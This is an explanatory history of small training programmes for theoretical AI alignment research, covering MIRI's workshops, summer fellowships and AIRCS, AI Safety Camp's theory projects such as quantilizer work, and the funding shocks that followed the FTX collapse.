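# Small training programmes for conceptual and agent-foundations alignment research

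## What these programmes try to produce, and who pays for them

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, including systems that may become more capable than their makers. Most alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. A much smaller group works on theory, asking what an agent is, what it means for an agent to have a goal, and which properties would make a very capable agent safe. Since the late 2010s, a handful of small programmes have tried to train people for this theoretical work. Some ran once, some were announced but never ran, and a few have lasted.

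### Conceptual research and agent foundations

Conceptual alignment research is work on what the alignment problem is and how it could be solved, done mainly by argument and definition rather than experiment. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) distinguishes it from "applied" research, which tests ideas experimentally and adapts existing fields such as reinforcement learning to alignment questions. Shimi's conceptual category includes the search for possible solutions and "deconfusion", the effort to clarify notions such as deception or power-seeking. Shimi was classifying pieces of research rather than people, and expected some work to fall in the middle.

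One problem in agent foundations is how to state a goal so that it still applies when a machine's theory of the world changes. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of scoring a machine by how much diamond the world contains after it has acted. The example is deliberately simple, since diamond is carbon in a known atomic arrangement and human values aren't involved. Even so, if the machine learns physics for itself and comes to model the world in quantum terms, without classical atoms, "more diamond" may refer to nothing in its model. The machine might then end up caring about nothing, as the Alignment Forum's *Agent foundations* page notes. The difficulty is clear without an experiment, and it is not obvious which experiment would remove it.

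Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents (their goals, beliefs, learning and self-reference), pursued for its bearing on AI alignment. The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that for years made up most of the alignment field. According to an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI gave its agenda this name in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second one it was starting. A research agenda here means a connected set of problems and methods that one researcher or group pursues over years. Agent foundations falls mostly within conceptual research. The diamond problem belongs to both, and becomes agent foundations once someone asks which mathematical class of world-models allows a goal to carry over.

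A purer example is the five-and-ten problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) approaches it through two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside and can treat it as a function from button presses to results. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change, so her own choice is one more fact about that world. An agent like Emmy that cares only about money should take the ten when offered a choice between a five-dollar note and a ten-dollar note.

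Demski and Garrabrant write the agent as a short program with access to its own source code and that of its environment, which gives it whatever amount it takes. The program searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take five I get x, and if I take ten I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the sentence "if I take five I get five, and if I take ten I get nothing". If P had a proof, the program would find it and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part is always true. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the program's own logic can prove this implication.

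Löb's theorem completes the argument. With □ for "is provable", the theorem is □(□P → P) → □P: if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, one can prove P. P therefore has a proof, and a program that searches for long enough finds it and takes the five dollars. More thinking does not help, since it is what leads the program to the proof. Ordinary probability has trouble here too. An agent certain that it will not take some action gives that action probability zero, so it must divide zero by zero to work out what would follow from the action. Researchers still need an account of "what would happen if I did otherwise" for a reasoner that can predict itself.

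The case for doing such theory first rests partly on an analogy with chess. Soares and Fallenstein recalled that Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play the game, because each step of a machine's calculation follows necessarily from the last, while a chess position does not dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves and works back from the final positions. No computer could do this, but engineers now had a definition of what their shortcuts approximated. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar definition for intelligence in general. They granted that application has often come before theory, but held that certain theoretical insights must come first where mistakes can kill people.

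Experimental alignment researchers spend their days differently from conceptual ones. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes experimental teams that test current models for risky behaviour, look for ways to reduce it, and do a great deal of programming. Alex Altair, who leads a small agent-foundations group called Dovetail, reports in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025) reading mathematics books, pacing, and trying to formulate and prove theorems, without ever feeling the need for an experiment. Altair argues that powerful agents do not exist yet and that current models do not show the phenomenon in question. Altair compares the work to Alan Turing's theory of computation, which Turing did not reach by running tests.

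One reader objected that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. The reader also argued that humans and current AI models are somewhat agent-like and available for study, so there is little reason to expect a theory that explains neither to apply to the first dangerous system. Another reader cited information theory and Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity as products of thought. The first replied that experiments had later separated the good ideas of that kind from the bad. Altair is right that a theorem needs no laboratory, but it is an empirical question whether any real system resembles the idealised agent closely enough for the theorem to apply, and the comparison with Turing does not settle it.

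The dispute has a practical side for beginners, because an experimenter often finds out from the data within days that an idea is bad, while a theorist mostly has to find out from another person.

### Why newcomers find entry hard

Those other people are few. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the technical side of the field had 604 full-time equivalents in 67 active organisations. It listed three active groups under "agent foundations": Dovetail with five people, CORAL (the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, led by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy) with two, and Orthogonal with one. These eight people are a little over one per cent of the technical total. The same table lists ten people at MIRI, with 2024 as the year of closure. The numbers are rough because their compiler worked from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and intuition. They also leave out most independent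 researchers and many academics, but even three times as many people would be only twenty-four.

The output is on the same scale. Arb Research, a consultancy that surveys technical AI safety every year, sorted the 2025 literature by agenda. The *Theory* page of its website lists ten papers under agent foundations and six under the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's programme to build a mathematical theory of agents and alignment from computational learning theory.

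With so few groups, there are few positions. 80,000 Hours finds fewer openings in theoretical research than in experimental research, especially for people who want to contribute to someone else's project rather than lead their own. It says most contributor positions are in universities, for example as doctoral students. The field also has few people able to supervise, and supervising beginners takes them away from research that perhaps nobody else is doing.

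There is also no agreed course of study. For theory, 80,000 Hours suggests reading about a topic for ten to a hundred hours, then spending as long again trying to have new ideas about it. It warns that many people who study alone struggle because they lack structure and mentorship. In 2021, adamShimi described recruitment as a trickle of people "who bashed their heads long enough against the Alignment Forum", the website where much of the discussion takes place. Shimi also met newcomers who had concluded from MIRI's papers that they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute, which Shimi thought was a mistake. By then, experimental work had far more people and prestige than theory. Shimi attributed this to experimental work being part of machine learning and using skills that universities already teach.

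Journals and conferences provide little of the missing feedback. According to Shimi, machine-learning venues almost never publish conceptual alignment research outside their workshops, and workshop papers count for less towards jobs or tenure. Ryan Carey, who wanted alignment researchers to publish in those venues, conceded that a paper like MIRI's "Logical Inductors" was very hard to publish there. A beginner therefore tends to get feedback on a draft from a comment thread or from whichever senior researcher has time to read it. Shimi later built Refine, one of the programmes in this history, around a list of such obstacles.

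Summer programmes are also short relative to the research. Altair, who began independent work at the start of 2022, likens the stage and scope of *My research agenda in agent foundations* to the beginning of a PhD. 80,000 Hours estimates that a doctorate takes four to six years. A summer programme lasts perhaps three months, and part of that is onboarding time, which a newcomer needs to learn the field before doing research in it. An evaluation in the programme's final week therefore covers only the first few per cent of the work.

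### Four forms of support

Organisers have answered these difficulties in four ways, which differ mainly in how much they ask of senior researchers.

A workshop or school lasts from a few days to several weeks. The organisers pay for the venue, food, accommodation and often travel, and a few researchers come to give lectures and talk with participants. Participants do not have to leave a job or degree, so a wide range of people can apply. The organisers want participants to learn the open problems and get to know one another, and they expect some to go on to something longer. Finished research is welcome but is not the main aim.

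A research incubator, modelled on the start-up incubator, helps participants form their own research agendas instead of joining an existing one. It needs money for stipends and living costs for a small cohort (the group taking part in one run) over some months, and a mentor who can criticise many kinds of idea that are not their own. Applicants must be willing to work on a question that nobody has endorsed. In Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues' dialogue *What's next for the field of agent foundations* (2023), one participant expressed the view of discovery behind this approach, hoping for a large number of people with varied expertise, of whom a small fraction would find "something fundamentally important". An incubator run on this principle should expect most of its participants to fail, so a single cohort of five or six is hard to judge.

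In an apprenticeship, a newcomer works on problems that a senior researcher sets within their own agenda. Funding covers a salary or stipend, often for longer than an incubator lasts, but the greater demand is on the senior researcher's attention every week. Only people who already know the right mathematics and find the agenda plausible are suitable applicants. The apprentice gets well-posed problems and a reader who can tell at once whether a proof matters. The aim is to produce results within the agenda and, eventually, a colleague. If the agenda turns out to be a dead end, the training is wasted except for whatever general skill the apprentice takes away.

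With an individual grant, a fund pays one person to study or do research outside a programme, typically for several months to a year, based on a written plan and a few references. This requires no mentor time unless the grantee finds a mentor, and the fund's own work is mostly reading applications. The grantee should produce what the plan promised, or enough of a track record to win another grant or a job. Grants suit people who can already direct their own work, but they don't reduce the shortage of feedback.

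Real programmes mix these forms. At AI Safety Camp, for example, a research lead proposes a project, picks a team and works with them on it. This is close to apprenticeship, although the lead may be fairly new to the field.

Organisers and funders judged all of these against two larger programmes. MATS, called SERI MATS in its first years, places early-career researchers with established alignment researchers for about ten weeks. 80,000 Hours notes that MATS mentors mainly do empirical work. PIBBSS runs a summer fellowship that pairs researchers from fields such as biology, philosophy and the social sciences with mentors in alignment.

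### The funders and the collapse of FTX

Almost none of this work earns money, and a few philanthropic sources have paid for most of it. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collects donations and makes small grants, many of them to individual alignment researchers, so newcomers often apply there first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs a grant-making process for organisations that work on existential risk, largely with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Because SFF supports organisations, a lone researcher or an informal group usually needs a registered charity to receive the grant for them.

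Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It has funded a great deal of alignment research but was sceptical of agent foundations from early on. When it made a grant to MIRI in 2016, it published strong reservations about the research. Alignment researchers' own doubts are partly about timing. adamShimi argued in 2021 that if very capable AI arrives soon and resembles today's neural networks, there is probably no time to complete the mathematics first. A programme that needs five years to produce a researcher is a poor investment for funders who expect the decisive period to come sooner, but a reasonable one for those who think experiments alone will not solve the problem.

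The fourth source, the FTX Future Fund, lasted nine months. It opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and its founders, and soon committed more than a hundred million dollars to causes including AI safety. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX could not pay them, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. Grantees who had already received their money worried about clawback. In a US bankruptcy the estate can sue to recover payments the company made in at least the two preceding years, and gifts are easier to recover than payments for purchases because the company received nothing in exchange. A recipient who had done nothing wrong might still have to repay a grant after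 spending it. Some therefore left the money untouched, and part of AI Safety Camp's funding was frozen for this reason. Others who had counted on the Future Fund turned to the three remaining funders, competing with everyone already applying there.

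## MIRI's workshops and summer fellows, and their end around 2020

Through most of the 2010s, anyone who wanted to work on agent foundations with other people had to get to know MIRI. Newcomers met MIRI at research workshops, in local groups called MIRIx, through a summer fellows programme and, from 2018, at short residential workshops for programmers. All of these except MIRIx had stopped by spring 2020, and MIRI did not restart them.

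### Research workshops and local groups

In November 2012 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, spent a week in Berkeley working with Paul Christiano, Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff on what they called the Löbian obstacle. A machine that rewrites itself needs a reason to trust its successor, and the obvious one would be a proof that everything the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem rules this out when both reason in the same system, because a system that could prove all its own proofs trustworthy could prove anything, including falsehoods. A consistent machine can therefore have such a proof only for a successor that reasons in a weaker system.

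MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 27 events between that week and July 2018, nearly all in Berkeley and most lasting between two days and a week. The longest ran for three weeks in April 2013. Its twelve participants worked, among other things, on programs that play the prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate) after reading each other's source code. Suppose a program cooperates whenever it can prove that its opponent will, and it plays against a copy of itself. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate. Löb's theorem, which also leads an agent to take the five-dollar note, then guarantees that such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate. The participants turned the result into a paper, "Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma".

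At first MIRI mostly invited the same people back, and all nine participants in its May 2014 workshop had attended before. It began inviting more newcomers in 2015. According to MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), it expected a surge of interest after a conference in Puerto Rico and set up six introductory workshops for that summer. Each lasted three days and covered one topic, such as decision theory. Nine or eleven people attended each workshop, including four MIRI researchers, a high ratio for a field with so few supervisors.

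MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) credits these workshops, along with a good fundraiser, for two full-time hires, Bárász and Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant had come to the first introductory workshop from UCLA and later led MIRI's work on agent foundations. The attendance lists suggest that others took the same route. Nate Soares appears as a Google employee and Jessica Taylor as a Stanford researcher in 2013, Abram Demski as a USC researcher from 2013, and Sam Eisenstat as a Twitter employee in 2015. MIRI later lists all four as staff. The lists also include people who went on to do alignment research elsewhere, such as Jan Leike and Ethan Perez. The lists can't show whether a weekend workshop in Berkeley changed anyone's plans, since MIRI was inviting people who already cared about the problem.

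MIRIx was the cheapest of the four. Garrabrant and some friends had wanted to run their own events like MIRI's, and MIRI suggested a name modelled on TEDx. MIRI reimbursed the organisers' expenses and sometimes sent a researcher to the first meeting. A meeting could be a few friends reading MIRI papers over snacks, or several days of research on one problem. MIRI hoped to get more people thinking about AI safety and to find people to invite to its workshops or hire. The MIRIx page lists fifteen groups, from Canberra to Zagreb. Each depended on one or two volunteers, and the groups did not always last. The Seattle group was restarting when MIRI published a field guide for MIRIx groups in 2019.

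### The summer fellows

The first MIRI Summer Fellows Program began in July 2015 and lasted three weeks. MIRI ran it with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches techniques for clearer thinking. It was a last-minute idea, and the organisers would run it only if they found at least fourteen good participants. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) credits it with bringing MIRI one full-time and two part-time researchers, although recruitment was not its main purpose.

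The 2016 summer fellows programme lasted sixteen days and had fourteen participants, including undergraduates, assistant professors and start-up founders. They started with a four-day CFAR retreat, then took a two-day course in MIRI's research agenda. Next, they worked together on research topics for three days, much as at a research workshop. They spent the last three days practising forecasting, talking with MIRI researchers and planning later collaboration.

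MIRI (2018) reported that its summer fellows programme received 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, so the acceptance rate fell from 40 per cent to under 18. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* advertised the 2018 edition as an 18-day course. That edition was more mathematical than the previous one, and MIRI thought it had explored alignment problems in more depth and started more collaborations. For the fifth edition, from 9 to 24 August 2019, MIRI (2019) sought mathematicians and programmers and interviewed finalists once or twice by Skype. Food and lodging were free at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, California. Fellows had to stay on site and have no large deadline just afterwards.

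The fellows' output is easiest to see in the posts from two "writing days", when every fellow had a day to write up ideas for the Alignment Forum. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) collects 28 posts from the first, by Joar Skalse, Linda Linsefors and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel among others. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2019* (Pace, 2019) collects those from the second, including several by John Wentworth, who became a prominent independent theorist. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) highlights Wentworth's posts and two by Daniel Kokotajlo. One of Kokotajlo's posts is about "commitment races", in which each of two bargaining agents has a reason to bind itself before the other does, and so before it has thought much. Kokotajlo wrote it after talking with Demski, who said it captured a good part of why he was turning away from classical decision theory.

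That is better evidence of intellectual exchange than a count of posts. But Pace also says the fellows had already been thinking about the ideas in the posts, so they may have done little more that day than write them down.

MIRI also ran more in-depth internships. Six interns spent ten weeks there in the summer of 2018, attended the fellows programme, and worked mainly on "tiling agents", the problem of successors that the Löbian obstacle makes hard. According to MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019), it hosted nine interns in 2018 for about two and a half months each, at a total cost of roughly $170,000, or about $19,000 per intern. Evan Hubinger, one of MIRI's interns, wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization" with Garrabrant and three outside collaborators, including Skalse. The paper is about what happens if training produces a model that pursues a different objective from the one its makers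 trained it on. Hubinger joined MIRI's staff in 2019.

### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research, which soon became its main one. Soares, by then executive director, hoped to find foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical adjustment that trains today's models. The work needed theorems as well as software, much of it written in the programming language Haskell. MIRI kept most of the work secret by default. It also set out to hire ten research staff by the end of 2019, and found engineers easier to recruit than theorists.

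AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) was the main way of finding them. From February 2018, MIRI and CFAR brought groups of about fifteen people to Bodega Bay for four or five days. MIRI promised to pay for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world (*AI Risk for Computer Scientists*). The workshops combined CFAR's thinking techniques with talks on forecasting and on rival views of the technical problem. Invitations went largely to communities such as functional programmers. MIRI's head of growth, Colm Ó Riain, writing as colm, told an applicant that the summer fellowship involved more mathematics and suited people interested in the problems of "Embedded Agency".

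MIRI ran eight of these workshops in 2018, with fifteen people at each. Of the roughly 120 participants, one joined its staff immediately, four became interns, about ten had good prospects of a job there within a year, and several went to other safety organisations. By December 2019, MIRI had added eight research staff in two years, and it typically drew its hires and candidates for job trials from AIRCS (MIRI, 2019).

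*AIRCS Workshop* is a detailed account by Arthur, a logician and programmer whom MIRI turned down. He applied after Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI researcher, urged software engineers to do so. After an online quiz and two hour-long calls, MIRI offered him a place at the workshop and a well-paid two-day programming test. Arthur liked the company, the pay and the care the staff took with people whom the subject might distress, but he disliked being both a guest and a candidate. The workshop included "circling", an exercise in which members of a group say what they are feeling, and some of those listening might have a say in whether he got an internship. Other participants wondered aloud why they were spending so much of the four days on this when they had come for AI. Arthur went home without knowing what a person could concretely do about alignment or what he would have done at MIRI, which rejected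 him half a week later.

Shlegeris replied that Arthur had misread some of what people told him, but agreed that the workshop had decided the matter and that the double role was awkward. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer whom MIRI had hired, had been to eight or ten AIRCS workshops and used them to learn how to discuss AI risk with colleagues. Another reader reported being just as confused as Arthur after a workshop, but it was a 2016 forerunner that CFAR had run without MIRI. The favourable testimony comes mostly from paid staff, while Arthur's comes from a disappointed applicant, as he points out himself. The two sides hardly disagree about how thin the technical content was, because the organisers never meant AIRCS to teach alignment research in four days.

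### Why they stopped

The four programmes ended at different times. MIRI's last listed research workshop was in July 2018, for its own interns and those of a Berkeley research centre. The last summer fellows programme ended in Bodega Bay in August 2019. AIRCS continued into early 2020, and MIRIx nominally existed until 2024.

The pandemic explains why the programmes stopped so suddenly. In December 2019 MIRI was planning ten AIRCS workshops for the next year and considering a shorter fellows programme. In March 2020 it moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas, and the pandemic made it impossible to fly fifteen strangers to a shared house. But the pandemic doesn't explain why the research workshops had ended almost two years earlier, or why nothing resumed once people had vaccines.

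MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, better explains why the AIRCS workshops did not resume, though not why they stopped nine months earlier. In it, Soares wrote that the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts on it. He did not know whether the fault lay with the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. Some staff were leaving and others were trying to rescue parts of the work, while the leadership looked for a new plan. MIRI had paid for AIRCS and lent it researchers in order to recruit for this research programme. CFAR decided not to revive the workshops more because they had lost that purpose than because of the pandemic.

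It explains the end of the summer fellowship less well. The fellowship brought people into agent foundations research, which MIRI did not abandon in 2020. In the same update, MIRI named Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism as its most interesting public work of the year. MIRI did not mention the fellows programme or give a reason for dropping it. Two circumstances probably mattered. MIRI had always hired slowly for agent foundations, from people it had got to know over time, so it had no urgent need to meet thirty more people while it was regrouping. And CFAR, which had supplied the venue and a good part of the teaching, did little outward-facing work in the two years after the pandemic began.

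Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the programmes' end, because MIRI announced its non-disclosure policy in 2018 and still ran eight AIRCS workshops and a fellows programme in 2019. The policy did make it harder to tell applicants what they would be working on, which may be part of why Arthur never found out. MIRI was not short of money either. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser.

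Staff time is harder to judge. MIRI put "a large share" of its capacity in 2018 into growing the team, and every workshop took researchers away from their own work. This made sense while MIRI believed that more people would speed up its main project. After December 2020 the leadership wanted to spend that time finding a project, although MIRI never gave this as the reason for ending a workshop.

### MIRI's withdrawal, and what was left in 2021

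The search did not produce a new technical plan that MIRI was willing to commit to. MIRI (2024) dates the scaling back of its alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, and its turn to governance and public awareness to 2023. By the spring of 2024 it was hiring again, for work such as advising policymakers and criticising AI companies' safety policies (MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, 2024). The agent-foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI said that Garrabrant and his colleagues were parting ways with it to continue as independent researchers. But one of them, abramdemski (2024), wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that the process leading to that decision had taken up much of his research time for half a year.

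During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee giving a personal view still called the team "a slam dunk at the time" for the ideas it had contributed. MIRI's next fellowship was in a different subject, technical governance. In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) invited applications for eight weeks of mostly remote work at $1,200 a week.

By 2021, newcomers could no longer enter the field through MIRI's programmes. *I applied for a MIRI job in 2020. Here's what happened next* describes applying for a software job in February 2020, in the hope of becoming a researcher later. MIRI promised to get in touch once the pandemic allowed it to hire again, but never did. Newcomers were left mostly with resources for working alone or with friends: the field guide for MIRIx groups, exercises on fixed-point theorems that Garrabrant had written to introduce the tools of agent foundations, and the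 online forums. A lucky beginner might also find a researcher willing to help informally. Hubinger had taken on Mark Xu and Adam Shimi in this way in 2020, and Shimi was soon trying to work out how to do the same for others.

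## AI Safety Camp: theory projects in a remote, part-time format

AI Safety Camp began while MIRI's programmes were still running and continued after they ended. Linda Linsefors, one of MIRI's summer fellows in 2018, started the camp and has run several editions with Remmelt Ellen, who had earlier co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands. The first camp met in person in 2018. By the end of 2023, the camp had run eight editions, with 251 participants in 74 teams, and had moved online.

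The camp covers all of AI safety, and theory is a small part of its work. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* (2025), which collects the results of the January to April 2025 edition, lists three projects under agent foundations and many more on the inner workings of language models, jailbreaks and campaigns to pause AI. The camp is unusually open to theorists. Anyone with some research experience can propose a theoretical question and recruit a team to work on it, whether or not an established researcher thinks the question is a good one.

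### From proposal to final presentation

Established mentors proposed the projects for the spring 2022 edition. In about 2023, the organisers switched to "research leads", who apply to run a project of their own. *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp* asks for some previous research experience. A year of a PhD, a research internship at an AI safety organisation, or an earlier programme such as MATS, PIBBSS or the camp itself is enough. The idea need not be original, as long as the lead understands it and can explain why it is worth pursuing.

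For the ninth edition, for example, would-be leads had to submit a proposal by 6 October 2023, according to *Apply to lead a project during the next virtual AI Safety Camp*. Those who met the deadline got an interview and help improving their proposals, and the refined versions were due on 3 November. A week later the organisers posted the accepted projects on the camp's website, and prospective team members had until 1 December to apply. The leads then had three weeks to choose their teams. After an opening weekend in mid-January, the teams met weekly until late April, when they gave their final presentations. Some teams continued afterwards.

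Letting the leads choose their own teams removed what had been the most time-consuming part of running the camp, reviewing applications from team members. Leads can also usually tell whether someone suits a project that needs particular skills, which reviewers often could not. They now write questions specific to their project and interview the people they might work with for three months.

Participants can keep a job or continue a degree during the camp. *AI Safety Camp, Virtual Edition 2023* gives the minimum commitment for team members as ten hours a week, including the weekly meeting. Over the fifteen weeks of the ninth edition, that minimum comes to 150 hours, or less than four weeks of full-time work. In a theory project, much of that time goes to onboarding.

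Research leads at AI Safety Camp may be inexperienced and guide even less experienced teams, but Linsefors argues that leading a project is much easier than mentoring (discussion under Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*). A mentor needs broad knowledge and judgement to help with whatever someone else is working on, while a research lead has to suggest one project, plan it and carry it out. The camp helps with the plan and requires leads to work on the project themselves. This takes more of their time than mentoring would, but they get help with work they already wanted to do. There are far more potential leads than well-known mentors, so the camp can grow without competing for the field's few senior researchers.

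The argument is convincing about whether a project will run, but less so about whether anyone on the team will notice a bad idea, which matters most in theory work. Linsefors did not try to settle that question in advance, and accepted almost any reasonable plan without large risks if the lead had thought about AI risk and could explain how the project might reduce it. Linsefors believed the solution to alignment may be something nobody has thought of yet. Participants could read the plans and decide for themselves.

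### Jeremy Gillen's team and soft optimisation

In 2023 Jeremy Gillen led a team of five on soft optimisation. An ordinary optimiser searches for the action with the highest score. If the score only roughly measures what people want, the top action may exploit the difference between the two. A soft optimiser aims for a high score without maximising it.

The team started from the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at MIRI in 2015. A quantilizer uses a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a careful person, would choose each possible action. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q. Then it picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

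Suppose a person would choose among 1,000 plans with equal probability, and let q be 0.1. The quantilizer picks one of the 100 highest-scoring plans at random. If the score wrongly ranks a disastrous plan first, the person would choose that plan once in 1,000 times, the quantilizer once in 100 times, and the ordinary optimiser every time.

This is one case of a general bound. Keeping only the top fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q and reduces all the others to zero. (An action on the borderline may keep only part of its probability.) So no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Let each action have some cost that is never negative and that the score may miss completely. Averaging over actions gives:

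expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most ten times that of the person whose choices it samples. If the person's choices do 5 units of unnoticed harm on average, the quantilizer's do at most 50, however wrong the score is. The disastrous plan reaches this tenfold limit, since its probability rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

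A smaller q brings higher scores but a weaker guarantee. At q = 0.001, only the top plan in the example remains, so the quantilizer acts as an ordinary optimiser. The guarantee also weakens when the agent acts repeatedly. Two successive choices at q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence a hundred times as likely, and three can make it a thousand times as likely. The bound also offers little protection if disaster is already fairly likely under the base distribution.

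Gillen's team planned to investigate variations of this algorithm, guided by the intuition that an agent unsure of its goal has a reason not to optimise hard. They instead spent most of the camp on the foundations, asking what an agent would have to know, or not know, about its goal for ordinary maximisation to be the wrong procedure from its designer's point of view.

Their answer partly contradicted their initial intuition. If the agent's beliefs about the true goal are well calibrated, maximising expected value is always best, because the agent has already allowed for its uncertainty. Problems arise when the result depends heavily on the agent's prior (the beliefs it starts with) and the designer gets that prior wrong.

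Suppose each action's score is its true value plus an error, with both drawn from bell curves centred on zero. If errors vary as much as values do, half of any high score is luck on average, so the agent should treat a score of 6 as a value of 3 and prefer that action to a safe one worth 2. But if the errors really have nine times the variance that the agent assumes, the same score means an average value of only 0.6, and the agent is wrong to give up the safe option. This happens often when an agent chooses among thousands of actions, because the highest scores tend to be those with the luckiest errors, a problem alignment researchers call Goodhart's curse. On this view, the case for soft optimisation rests on the designer's doubts about the agent's prior, and the agent's own doubts about its goal are not enough.

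The team wrote this up as "Soft-optimization, Bayes and Goodhart", and explored a few side questions, such as how to find an action that is very likely to be good enough. Thomas Kwa, an alignment researcher who knew Gillen and whose work the post cites, estimated that the team had spent 24 person-weeks on it. Kwa thought it was a bit lower in quality and volume than one of Kwa's own posts, which had taken nine person-weeks. A team member replied that 12 to 15 was more likely, and that the team were beginners who had spent much of the time learning the subject, which they found hard to do part-time. Both are probably right, since the post was modest as research and a good part of the labour went into training.

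Benjamin Kolb, a member of Gillen's team, came back in 2025 to lead a project that tested quantilizers in practice. According to *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, researchers had received the concept well but had hardly tried it out. The usual way to restrain a trained system is KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which penalises the system for drifting from a reference policy, a default way of behaving that serves as the base distribution. The penalty applies to the average drift, so an action with a high enough score can still become hundreds of times as likely as it was under the reference policy, whereas a quantilizer caps the increase for every action.

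Kolb's team built practical versions of the quantilizer and compared them with the penalty method on a standard multi-step task and a language-model task. The quantilizers did better on both. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the team had trouble finding settings with a suitable reference policy and tested only these two. The project is still a good example of what the camp hopes for, since a newcomer to a theoretical question was leading an experiment on it two years later.

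### Other theory projects

Abram Demski's 2025 project, "Understanding Trust", was run more like an apprenticeship. Demski, who had left MIRI the year before, gave a talk on the project's research agenda most weeks and met each of the four participants individually. They helped revise Demski's paper on the approach, and two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors. Hsia and Roman Malov were still meeting Demski regularly months later. The team also recorded the talks so that others could learn the agenda. Few camp teams get this much of a senior theorist's time, and Linsefors's model is meant to work without it.

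The other two agent-foundations projects of 2025 had smaller teams. Matthias G. Mayer and two others continued theoretical work on factored space models, which they hoped would help in designing interpretable AI systems. Johannes G. Mayer's team studied how an agent could efficiently model simple but open-ended computable environments. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* gives the aims of both projects but no findings. Alex Altair of Dovetail has also run a camp project.

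Conceptual work outside agent foundations can be even looser. Autostructures, a large project in the same edition, aimed to replace fixed mathematical models with ones that an AI system generates as needed from informal notes and conversations. The team built prototype interfaces and tools, including one for extracting formal structure from a researcher's intuitions. Readers who think alignment needs theorems will find little of value in the project, but it may interest those who think no single definition can capture notions such as deception. Linsefors's policy of trying everything allows for both this kind of project and more formal ones.

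A project proposed for the 2026 edition takes a different approach to the subject of Gillen's team. In *AI Safety Camp 11* (2025), which lists 27 projects, Jobst Heitzig proposes to design and program agents that "softly" maximise a measure of the long-term power of all humans, rather than any measure of what people want. Power here means roughly how well people could achieve a very wide range of possible goals. Such an agent would not have to find out which goals people actually have, but it would need a good model of how the world responds to it and to them, and estimates of how rational people are and of their habits and social norms. Heitzig expects this to be safer mainly because an agent that gained power at humans' expense would lower its own score. The measure of power could itself be subtly wrong, which is presumably why the agents would maximise it only softly.

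Demski also co-led a project that year with Sahil Kulshrestha, who had been a co-lead of Autostructures, and a third researcher, TJ. They planned to examine an argument that AI systems will struggle for some time to act as coherent agents even as they become more intelligent, much as language models still make silly mistakes. Sean Herrington's team wanted to find the smallest set of assumptions that would imply human extinction by AI, and expected to publish it as a post or a series. These plans all date from November 2025, before the teams had formed.

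### Frozen grants and a volunteer edition

None of this costs much by the field's standards, but the camp has been short of money since FTX collapsed. By July 2022 it had received $290,000 from the FTX Future Fund, $180,000 from Effective Altruism Funds (the LTFF's parent organisation) and $130,000 from SFF, according to EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp*. Nearly half of this came from FTX, and the organisers froze $255,000 in case it was clawed back. In June 2023 they also had to freeze a year's salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator left.

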